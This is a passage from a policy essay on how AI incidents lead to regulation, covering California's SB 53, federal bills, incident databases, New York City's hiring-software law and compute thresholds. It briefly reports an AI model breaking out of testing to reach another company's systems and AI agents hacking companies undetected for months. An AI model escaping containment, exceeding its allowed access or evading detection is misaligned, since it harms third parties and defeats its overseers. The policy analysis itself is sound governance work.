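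The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the hack. He probably can't penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for failing to report an incident that the state believes did not have to be reported. However, the law also lets him sue a large developer that does not follow its own published safety framework or makes misleading statements about it. Such a suit may be more promising, because it would not depend on how much damage the models did.

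### Congress and the White House

Members of Congress demanded important records from OpenAI after the break-in, with little success. Several have since proposed new laws. Representative Ro Khanna does not regret opposing SB 1047, and Mission Local quotes him as saying that the federal government is the better place to regulate such risks.

By early December 2026 there were three main proposals, none of which had passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government stop dangerous ones. They differ in how much further they would go.

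| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Likely effect on a break-in during testing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on what the evaluations cover |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release | Approval could come too late |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended actions that harm third parties | Evaluators might notice it, and the victim could have a claim |

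The SAFE AI Act fits this incident best. It would let the government limit how fast the capabilities of AI systems grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles California's permits for driverless cars. But unlike a driverless car that hasn't left the workshop, an AI model still in the laboratory can affect the public, because it can reach other people's computers if the laboratory fails to contain it.

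The White House wants a single national standard that would override nearly all state AI laws. It published its wishes for such a law in March 2026, according to Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026). The three proposals in Congress would instead leave stricter state laws in place. Under SB 53, California can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law also provides that it ceases to apply wherever it conflicts with a federal law that overrides it, and a weak federal standard could then leave the public with less information than it gets now.

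### Whether to wait for evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so fast, a government that responds too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while one that delays may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but governments have less time to decide.

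SB 53 offers some support for waiting. Lawmakers took the risk seriously and had a report by leading researchers to draw on, but their definition probably did not cover the first well-known incident. Three states now have that wording, and each will have to amend it separately. If lawmakers had waited a year, they could have described what actually happened. Rules also cost money, and Newsom's worry about a false sense of security was reasonable, since people may assume that a state with an incident reporting law will hear about incidents.

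Waiting does not guarantee a good definition either. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, after decades of experience with such attacks. Four years later, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still unsettled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The main argument against waiting is that companies hold most of the evidence and may never share it unless they have to. The preamble to Newsom's order mentions AI agents that worked undetected for months to hack other companies. If nobody has to report such incidents, legislators who want proof of the risk depend on companies to volunteer it. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, compared the veto of SB 1047 to waiting for an attack before planning a response. A former OpenAI employee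 estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it is much harder to know whether its audits would have prevented the break-in.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it makes companies produce evidence for later rules. The plan is sensible, but the law's definition of a reportable incident undermines it. Three of the definition's four parts apply only after someone has been hurt or the damage has become enormous, when the government would probably already know about the incident without a report.

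The case for waiting to require incident reports is therefore weak. Reports cost little and can be confidential, and a legislature can narrow the duty later if it brings in too many trivial cases. Waiting makes more sense for rules that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a compulsory kill switch. It is still unclear what would work, which is why Newsom's order asked the agency about technical feasibility. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but Wiener points out that anyone can already download and modify countless open models, many developed abroad, and a switch in California would not reach those copies.

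## Which incidents lead to rules

Dutch parents waited more than six years for relief from the rule that made them repay whole years of childcare benefit. A US ruling on cloned voices took effect 18 days after the fake Biden robocall, although the robocall did far less damage than the Dutch rule.

The day counts in the table below start from the harm itself: the first run of the Dutch risk model in April 2013, the Cruise crash, the robocall, Sewell Setzer's death, and the surge in Grok images on 31 December 2025. For the Hugging Face break-in, the count starts from the company's announcement on 16 July 2026. An official act here means an order, a court ruling or a new law, but not the opening of an inquiry.

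| Case | Who was harmed | Visibility | Was blame clear? | Instrument | Days to first official act | Days to a binding rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | Tens of thousands of parents, and their children | Low for years | No, the model, staff and courts all played a part | Court ruling and decree, later the AI Act | About 2,400 | About 2,450 for repayments; AI Act duties postponed |
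| Robotaxis (Cruise) | One pedestrian | High | Yes, for the dragging | Permit suspension, later state regulations | 22 | 939 |
| Fake Biden robocall | Thousands of voters | High | Within five weeks | New reading of a 1991 law | 12 | 18 |
| Companion chatbots | Teenagers and their families | Low until the parents sued | Disputed | New state laws | About 450 | About 620 in New York, 670 in California |
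| Grok images | A very large number of people, mostly women | Very high | Mostly; users and xAI shared it | National blocks, later an EU ban | 10 | 37 in Britain, 336 in the EU |
| Hugging Face break-in | One company | Low until announced | Yes, after five days | Governor's order to state agencies | 64 | None by early December 2026 |

How quickly officials act seems to depend mostly on the legal instrument they use. The three fastest acts all used existing powers: Indonesia could block Grok, the FCC could interpret its statute, and California's DMV could suspend a permit. The two fastest binding rules also rested on existing texts. Britain, for example, only had to bring into force an offence that Parliament had passed the year before. New rules took at least 336 days, and the Dutch decree on repayments took about 2,450. The EU ban was the quickest of the new rules, and its supporters could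 add it to a bill that was already in progress.

The number of victims doesn't predict at all how quickly a rule follows. Visibility is a better predictor, but the three most visible harms were also the ones that some authority had the power to address, so the table doesn't show which of the two explains the speed. Clear blame wasn't enough to produce a quick rule. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in within five days, but no binding rule had followed after 20 weeks.

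An agency that has the power to act may still wait for a second incident. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after three of the company's cars entered a closed freeway lane in November 2026. Seven Waymo cars had done much the same in May, 177 days before the restriction.

The day counts are less exact than they look. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dutch scandal as an example of an incident without a clear start or end. Editors could also record it as one event or as a separate incident for every family. If the count started with the National Ombudsman's report of August 2017, the decree on repayments would have taken about 870 days instead of 2,450. The chatbot laws also look faster if the count starts with the first lawsuit, in October 2024, when the public learned of Setzer's death. California's first law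 took effect a little over 14 months later.

### How often a rule follows

Six cases can't show how rarely incidents lead to rules. The best available estimate comes from *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a collection that volunteers maintain from public sources. The researchers identified ten kinds of response by hand, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for each kind in every incident.

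| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Fine, prosecution or other punishment | 114 | 11% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |

The 79 changes of law or policy include changes to companies' own policies, such as TikTok's decision to publish its privacy policy in Dutch. Regulators or governments led the change in 54 incidents, or about 5%. Those changes include a Taiwanese law against making and spreading deepfakes and a South Korean ban on possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes.

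The true figure could be higher or lower than 5%. On a sample that people had also coded, the model was right about the kind of response 87% of the time, which is good for common responses but risky for rare ones. If it wrongly recorded a change of law or policy in 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 79 would be mistakes. The figure could instead be too low, because recent incidents may still lead to rules. The data end in December 2024 and include Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, but the California law that followed it came in 2025.

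Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, seem to find a far stronger official reaction. They collected 9,705 entries from three databases, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to sort the reported responses into 32 types. Depending on the database, 33.5% to 44.6% of the classified entries mentioned legal, regulatory or enforcement action.

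That category covers much more than new rules, including private lawsuits, arrests and the opening of official investigations. The percentages also leave out 2,803 entries in which the model found no response. The researchers used only the first article linked to each incident, which would usually have appeared long before any new statute. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that reporters are more likely to cover a lawsuit than a software fix, so the share of legal responses is probably inflated. The study shows that legal responses are often reported soon after an incident, but it provides little evidence of how often the law changes.

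### Whether existing duties left a trace

A third study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), searched reports of 480 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026, for signs of compliance with nine existing provisions. These came from the EU AI Act, the GDPR, and a voluntary risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

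Of the 480 incidents, 77.1% showed no evidence of the monitoring after release that the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, and only 0.4% showed evidence of a data protection impact assessment. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 456 of the incidents, and the organisations' own monitoring detected the other 24.

These numbers don't show that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents happened before the 2024 AI Act, and others happened outside the EU. A news story about a faulty system would also rarely mention an impact assessment, even if the company had made one. For the GDPR, Mumtaz and colleagues classed 92.2% of the relevant incidents as having too little evidence to judge.

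They counted 87.5% of the incidents that an organisation detected itself as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. Some of this gap comes from the scoring method, because they used the way an incident was detected as one of the signs of compliance.

The study also reports that 57.5% of incidents involved a recall, suspension or withdrawal of the system. Xiao and colleagues found product or content removals in 11% of their incidents and permanent discontinuation in 4%. The two studies used different samples and methods, and the first study's search for words such as "shutdown" may have picked up articles that mention a shutdown when no system was withdrawn. The true rate matters because a company that quickly withdraws a harmful product may also remove the pressure for a rule, though neither study tested this.

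The finding that outsiders detect most incidents is more useful. It suggests that the process leading to a rule usually starts with someone who has no access to the system and has to persuade others that it caused the harm. However, the database was built from public reports, so it was bound to contain few problems that companies found and fixed quietly.

### Whether clear blame helps

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that, if anything, rules tend to come later when it is clear who is responsible for an incident. The paper analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, whose editors had tagged responses to 48 of the incidents.

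Incidents drew a response more often when the developer and deployer were both unknown (roughly 15%) than when one known organisation had developed and deployed the system (roughly 4%). The first group, most of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. The second made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response.

The editors had meant to tag official statements by developers and deployers, but almost all the responses they tagged were from other people, often victims, parents or legislators. So the anonymous incidents drew more public demands for action, not more answers from those responsible. Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilised because they had no one to hold to account.

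Timing may explain part of the result. The editors began tagging responses in 2023, the year recorded deepfake incidents surged, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Older incidents involving a known company were less likely to be tagged. Forty-eight incidents are also too few to separate the effect of deepfakes from the effect of anonymity.

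People may blame different parties depending on who gets hurt. The database contained 41 incidents in which Teslas crashed and harmed their users. People have typically blamed the human driver for crashes like these, but when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to sell the system.

How the harm arises probably matters too. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system does damage simply because of where it is deployed.

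The robocall and the Grok images were largely misuse, and officials responded to both within two weeks. The Dutch scandal combined AI error, poor human oversight and a harmful setting, and the response took years. Misuse may bring faster responses partly because legislators can ban it without first deciding how well a system ought to work. But the Cruise crash, an AI error, also brought a quick response, so the type of failure can't fully explain the difference in speed.

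### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry security image of the thief to Williams' driving licence photo. The police then showed a set of photos, including his, to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

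The photo line-up failed as an independent check because facial recognition picks out people who resemble the suspect. An innocent man picked out this way will probably also look right to a person comparing pictures.

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024, almost four and a half years after the arrest. By then facial recognition software had contributed to at least three false arrests in the city. The settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone on the basis of a facial recognition match alone, or of a photo line-up that follows directly from one. Richards and colleagues note that the police response added safeguards but also stressed the technology's benefits.

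These rules apply to only one police department. In 2024, Maryland passed a law that bars arrests based only on a facial recognition match, but Congress had passed no national limit by the time Detroit settled. Several technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, but those pauses were voluntary, and a company can end one at any time.

Richards and colleagues found only one tagged response, the one from Detroit, among incidents in which a government used another organisation's AI and harmed the public. They were surprised that wrongful arrests had caused so little debate. In another case, prosecutors in Chicago relied on audio from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire. An innocent man spent nearly a year in jail before the prosecutors dropped the charge for lack of evidence.

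### Insurers' automated denials of care

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He had a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the American public health insurance for older people. According to the complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, the company stopped paying for his nursing-home therapy after 19 days because a program called nH Predict had estimated how long he would need it. His family paid for his care until he died in July 2023. UnitedHealth says the program only guides staff and doesn't decide coverage.

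The complaint alleges that more than 90% of such denials are reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The reversal rate isn't the program's error rate, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate helps explain why such a problem can last. In the Netherlands, too, only about 4% of the claims that the risk model selected led to a formal objection.

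Insurance did get rules, partly because federal officials already supervised these plans. From January 2024, a Medicare rule required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. In February 2024, twelve weeks after the lawsuit, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help make a decision, but the decision still had to follow this rule. A California law in force since January 2025 goes further by requiring a licensed doctor or other health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity.

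The rules still leave insurers a lot of discretion. A doctor can sign a denial after hardly looking at it, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the doctor simply followed the software. California's law doesn't cover Medicare Advantage plans, which federal law governs. In February 2025 the judge in the Lokken suit dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, and let the family continue mainly with breach of contract.

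### What was missing

In both examples, a person acted on the software's output before the harm occurred. A detective asked for the arrest, and an insurer's employee denied the claim. The organisation could therefore describe the AI as merely an aid, much as the Dutch finance ministry stressed that its model only picked claims for staff to check. In the Grok and robocall cases, by contrast, anyone could see or hear what the AI had made.

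The victims were also harmed one at a time, and most had other reasons to stay quiet. People who have just been arrested may not want publicity, and very ill people may not have the strength to appeal. Nobody had to publish how many matches led to a wrong arrest or how many patients lost care after a prediction, so outsiders couldn't easily show that the cases formed a pattern.

There was also no regulator who could stop the facial recognition system behind the arrests. Police departments in most of the United States need no permit to use the technology, and the police, who would normally investigate a crime or an injury, were the ones using it. The Dutch state was in a similar position with its own benefits department. These are only two examples, but governments seem slower to restrict their own use of AI after it causes harm than to restrict a company's.

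### Weighing the explanations

How quickly officials first act depends mainly on whether they already have the legal power to do so. Abraham and colleagues explain why by comparing self-driving cars with deepfakes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber stopped its tests at once, and regulators knew whom to call because a few companies ran identifiable fleets under permits. By contrast, users had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority could have issued a recall.

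A legal power has an effect only if someone uses it. The GDPR applied to the Dutch risk model from May 2018, but the data protection authority didn't publish its findings until July 2020.

This also helps explain the finding that anonymous incidents provoke more demands for action. Officials who can reach a company may be able to deal with the problem under existing law, but victims are more likely to ask for a new law when nobody can find the culprit. Grok is a partial exception, since officials knew which company to contact and the EU still wrote a ban.

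Organised families seem to matter most for new statutes. Adam Raine's mother campaigned for New York's second chatbot law. In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that its students had circulated fake nude images of girls at the school. The police never recovered the images, so there was little physical evidence and no strong criminal case. Richards and colleagues describe how parents organised meetings and a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington. Two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against fake nude images, and New Jersey made such images a crime in April 2025.

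Families can keep an issue alive after reporters lose interest, and few politicians want to argue with a grieving parent. But campaigning isn't always enough. Dutch parents and their lawyer fought for years, and Williams had help from the American Civil Liberties Union, a large and experienced organisation.

An identifiable victim helps less than expected. Williams had a name, a family and a clear story, but his case led to a new policy in only one city. The robocall led to the fastest rule in the table, although it had no comparable victim. The voters who later sued had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. A named victim may matter more for whom a rule protects. Adam's Law and the Westfield campaign dealt with children who resembled the victims, while the FCC's ruling protected anyone with a phone.

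Media coverage is the hardest explanation to test, because it can be either a cause or a result of government action. Reporters exposed the Dutch scandal and helped force the government to act. But they also cover an incident because a regulator has opened an investigation or a senator has proposed a bill. Counting articles after the fact would therefore overstate the influence of coverage. The number of reports in the AI Incident Database is an especially poor measure, because it depends on how long a few volunteers keep searching.

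Industry consent makes a law easier to pass. California's governor vetoed a chatbot bill that companies had opposed and signed another the following year after OpenAI joined the negotiations. But consent isn't necessary, since New York passed its stricter law over business objections. Consent may also have a drawback, because a company that helps write a rule can ask for exemptions.

The evidence suggests that officials act quickly if they already have a suitable power and a target within reach, while a new statute depends more on people who keep pressing for it and on having a draft ready. Visibility helps with both. This account fits most of the cases, but there are so few that other accounts would fit nearly as well.

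### The limits of the evidence

All six cases in the table were chosen because officials responded to them. Features they share, such as press coverage, may be just as common among incidents that drew no official response. Including Williams and Lokken only partly corrects for this, since both had lawyers and became well known. The harms that led to no rule are probably little known.

The databases don't solve this, because they also depend on the press. Abraham and colleagues could measure how much this distorts the record of self-driving incidents, since California requires companies to report every collision during testing. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions in a month. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match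 and 0 is no relationship. Allowing for late reporting raised the correlation only to about 0.2.

Some of that gap is reasonable, since minor collisions aren't newsworthy. But the database also missed sharp changes in the official figures. Hoffmann expects less spectacular mechanisms, such as integration harm, to be especially underrepresented, and points out that some harms, like the effect of heavy AI use on education, never appear as separate incidents.

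Even the total number of incidents depends on how researchers count them, and they do so differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists several unsettled questions, including whether the same failure in a thousand places is one incident or a thousand. A study that counted every faulty chatbot reply separately would find that almost no incidents lead to rules, while one that grouped them all together would find that most do.

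### What data would separate the explanations

A better study would choose incidents at random from compulsory reports, complaints or court files, before anyone knew whether they would lead to rules. Researchers would record who was harmed, which laws already applied, whether victims had organised, and how much media coverage the incident received before the first official action. They would then follow every incident for perhaps five years and count failed bills as well.

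A study of which incidents lead to rules would have to be large. If about 5% of incidents lead to a government rule, 1,000 incidents would yield only 50 rules for testing at least five explanations, several of which often apply to the same incident. Researchers would also need a way to decide whether a rule responded to an incident or was coming anyway, as the FCC's ruling on cloned voices may have been.

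An easier approach is to compare places that faced the same harm at the same time. Grok's images appeared in Britain, the EU and the United States within days, and people in all three could read much the same news. Because the three had different laws, comparing them could show how much existing legal powers matter. Waymo's cars made similar mistakes at roadworks in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, under different state rules. Such comparisons can't remove every difference between governments, but researchers could begin them now with public records.

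## Definitions and thresholds that miss their target

A legislature can respond quickly to an incident and still write a rule that doesn't apply to the next one. Drafters have to say which systems and companies the rule covers, and after an incident they tend to describe the system that caused it. If that description is narrow, the rule doesn't cover a slightly different product. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident probably left out the first well-known case, and a developer could perhaps avoid New York's first companion chatbot law by removing one feature. A broad description covers more future harms, but it also covers harmless uses and gives the regulator more companies to watch.

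Rules that cover too little or too much are a much older problem than AI. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. If a town council wrote such a rule after a car hit a child, banning "cars" would leave out motorcycles, while banning "anything with wheels" would include prams.

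The harm from a broad definition depends on the duty attached to it. If a rule covers prams by mistake, banning them is absurd, but requiring their owners to register them is only a nuisance. This is one argument for starting with disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours compulsory transparency for advanced AI because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But even a disclosure rule has to define who must disclose, and New York City's law on hiring software shows how badly that definition can go wrong.

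### New York City's law on hiring software

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". In November 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

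The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The employer must also use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted this phrase narrowly. Under its rules, the law applies only if the employer

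- relies on the output alone,
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

A bank might use a program to score job applicants. If the score counts for 40% of the decision, and the interview and work experience for 30% each, the law applies. If the bank changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for experience, the law no longer applies, although most applicants would probably get the same result. Many recruiters use no fixed weights. They can say they looked at the score along with everything else, and an outsider could hardly prove that the score mattered most.

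The department had some reason to be cautious, since a broad reading of "assist" could have covered nearly every program that sorts applications. But it let employers decide whether the law applied, and those that decided it didn't had no duty to tell anyone.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

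The city's law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of discrimination, but an employer with a ratio of 0.50 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Xiao and colleagues mention this gap, and also cite critics who say that an employer can comply in form by adding a human reviewer. Publishing a very low ratio could still invite a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law, which gives an employer with bad results another reason to conclude that the city's law doesn't cover its tool.

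In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers for the required information, looking as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.80.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in a way that fell outside the definition. When an employer has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is violating the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The good audit results are also hard to interpret, because employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish.

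The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

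The narrow definition was only part of the problem. The department also relied on complaints from applicants, who usually can't know that a program has scored them, and it missed problems at companies it had already reviewed. A wider definition alone would have given the same department more employers to check. An easier improvement would be to require every employer that uses scoring software to state whether it considers the tool covered, and why, and to treat failure to do so as a violation. The law was still in force when the comptroller reported, and better enforcement would not change its definition.

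### How ChatGPT broke the EU's categories

New York's definition depends on how an employer uses a tool, while the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted systems by their "intended purpose", the use the developer meant them for. The draft classed a program for grading exams as high-risk, but not a spam filter.

This worked for software with a single purpose. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, could grade an exam or write a contract, though OpenAI had not built it specifically for either. Under the draft, a school that used such a chatbot for grading might have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have had to document training data it had never seen, while the company that chose the data might have had few duties.

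Member states had noticed the gap before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired their negotiations, proposed to leave general-purpose systems largely outside the law. In 2022 France proposed to apply some of the high-risk duties to these systems. The member states agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left most of the details to a later act. ChatGPT made that delay much harder to defend, because within months millions of people were using a product the draft barely addressed.

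The European Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. A compromise in December created two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

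The draft failed because a new kind of product had appeared. ChatGPT's release was not an AI incident, so a more careful study of past harms might not have helped. Negotiators needed to separate the two levels without relying on intended use, and they chose the amount of computation used in training as the criterion.

### How to count operations

A compute threshold applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold.

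Developers can estimate the number before training begins. For a typical language model, it is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four when the training program corrects the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line. With 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over California's.

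Both laws count computation beyond the first training run. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The preamble to the AI Act also mentions generating synthetic training data. Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses after release. This gap is growing, because a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, and a user can run many copies at once.

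Legislators had practical reasons for choosing compute. SB 53 shifts attention from the users of AI to its developers (MultiState, 2025), so it needs a test that developers can apply to themselves. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. They also require thousands of expensive chips, so a high threshold exempts universities and most startups without a separate exception. A company also knows before it starts training whether it is likely to have duties, which it couldn't know under a law based on a model's abilities.

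The exact thresholds largely reflect the models of 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when no known model had reached it, and Californian legislators kept the figure after President Trump revoked the order. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, then the best-known advanced model, had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which put it just above the European threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised legislators to decide first what they wanted to achieve.

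### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training runs. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less". It also reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes the comparison with SB 53's threshold fair.

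In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the law's threshold. But a law on frontier models that leaves out most of a leading developer's releases still misses many of the models it was meant to cover.

The main cause is that developers now need less training compute to reach the same capability, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes to better software. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2026 model would then fall far below California's threshold and only just above the European one.

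California's legislators had considered a related problem, warning in a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Claude models differ because they come from a large company and some were at the frontier.

The two laws treat a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations very differently. The table assumes a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that releases its models in both places.

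| Training operations | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Frontier model, with all duties | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | Not a frontier model | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | Not a frontier model | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates it |

The European threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ floating-point operations as having systemic risk after considering other evidence, such as its test results or number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. California has no similar way to designate an individual model below its threshold.

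Other parts of SB 53 help only a little. A company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ counts as a frontier developer, but the transparency reports and incident reports concern frontier models. If a smaller Claude model escaped from a test and caused enormous damage, Anthropic might have no duty under SB 53 to report it. There are two partial exceptions:

- If a developer fine-tunes a frontier model, the new version inherits the original's operations and stays above the threshold. The definition doesn't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a new, smaller model on the outputs of a large one, so a distilled model may escape.
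- If a large developer's published safety framework promised to cover all its models, the attorney general could arguably enforce that promise. But the company could withdraw it, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

Laws that don't mention compute still apply to smaller models. Adam's Law covers companion chatbots of any size, and the European ban on nudification systems depends on what a system produces. The gap is in coverage of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 was supposed to address.

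Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ would close much of the gap for now, but it would also cover more companies. In October David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill by Anthropic that used this figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

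Kaplan's figures, which came four days after those later remarks, undercut the second argument, because a threshold near 10²⁷ would have excluded most of the year's Claude models. The first argument is stronger. As chips get cheaper, more startups will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations, and many of their models will be far behind the best. A single threshold can therefore miss an efficient leading developer while covering an ordinary startup, and raising or lowering it makes one of these errors worse.

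backslashN sees a wider problem for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing centres. If dangerous models need less compute than inspectors assume, developers could train them in centres that nobody is watching.

### Capability tests, revenue and users

Capability tests measure the danger more directly. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

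The results can be hard to turn into a legal threshold. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 5 succeed without the model and 12 with it. The success rate rises from 10% to 24%, but with groups this small the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 28 percentage points. A legislature would also have to decide how large an increase is too large. Bigger trials would reduce the uncertainty, but a developer would have to repeat them for each important model.

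Tests also become less useful as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains that researchers could once cite tasks that models failed as evidence of what the models couldn't do. By early 2026, models were solving so much of METR's set of long tasks that the set no longer served this purpose well. Passing every test shows that a model is capable, but not how capable. Developers might also try less hard to bring out a model's abilities if a high score would bring new duties. And because the tests require a trained model, they come late for rules about safety during training.

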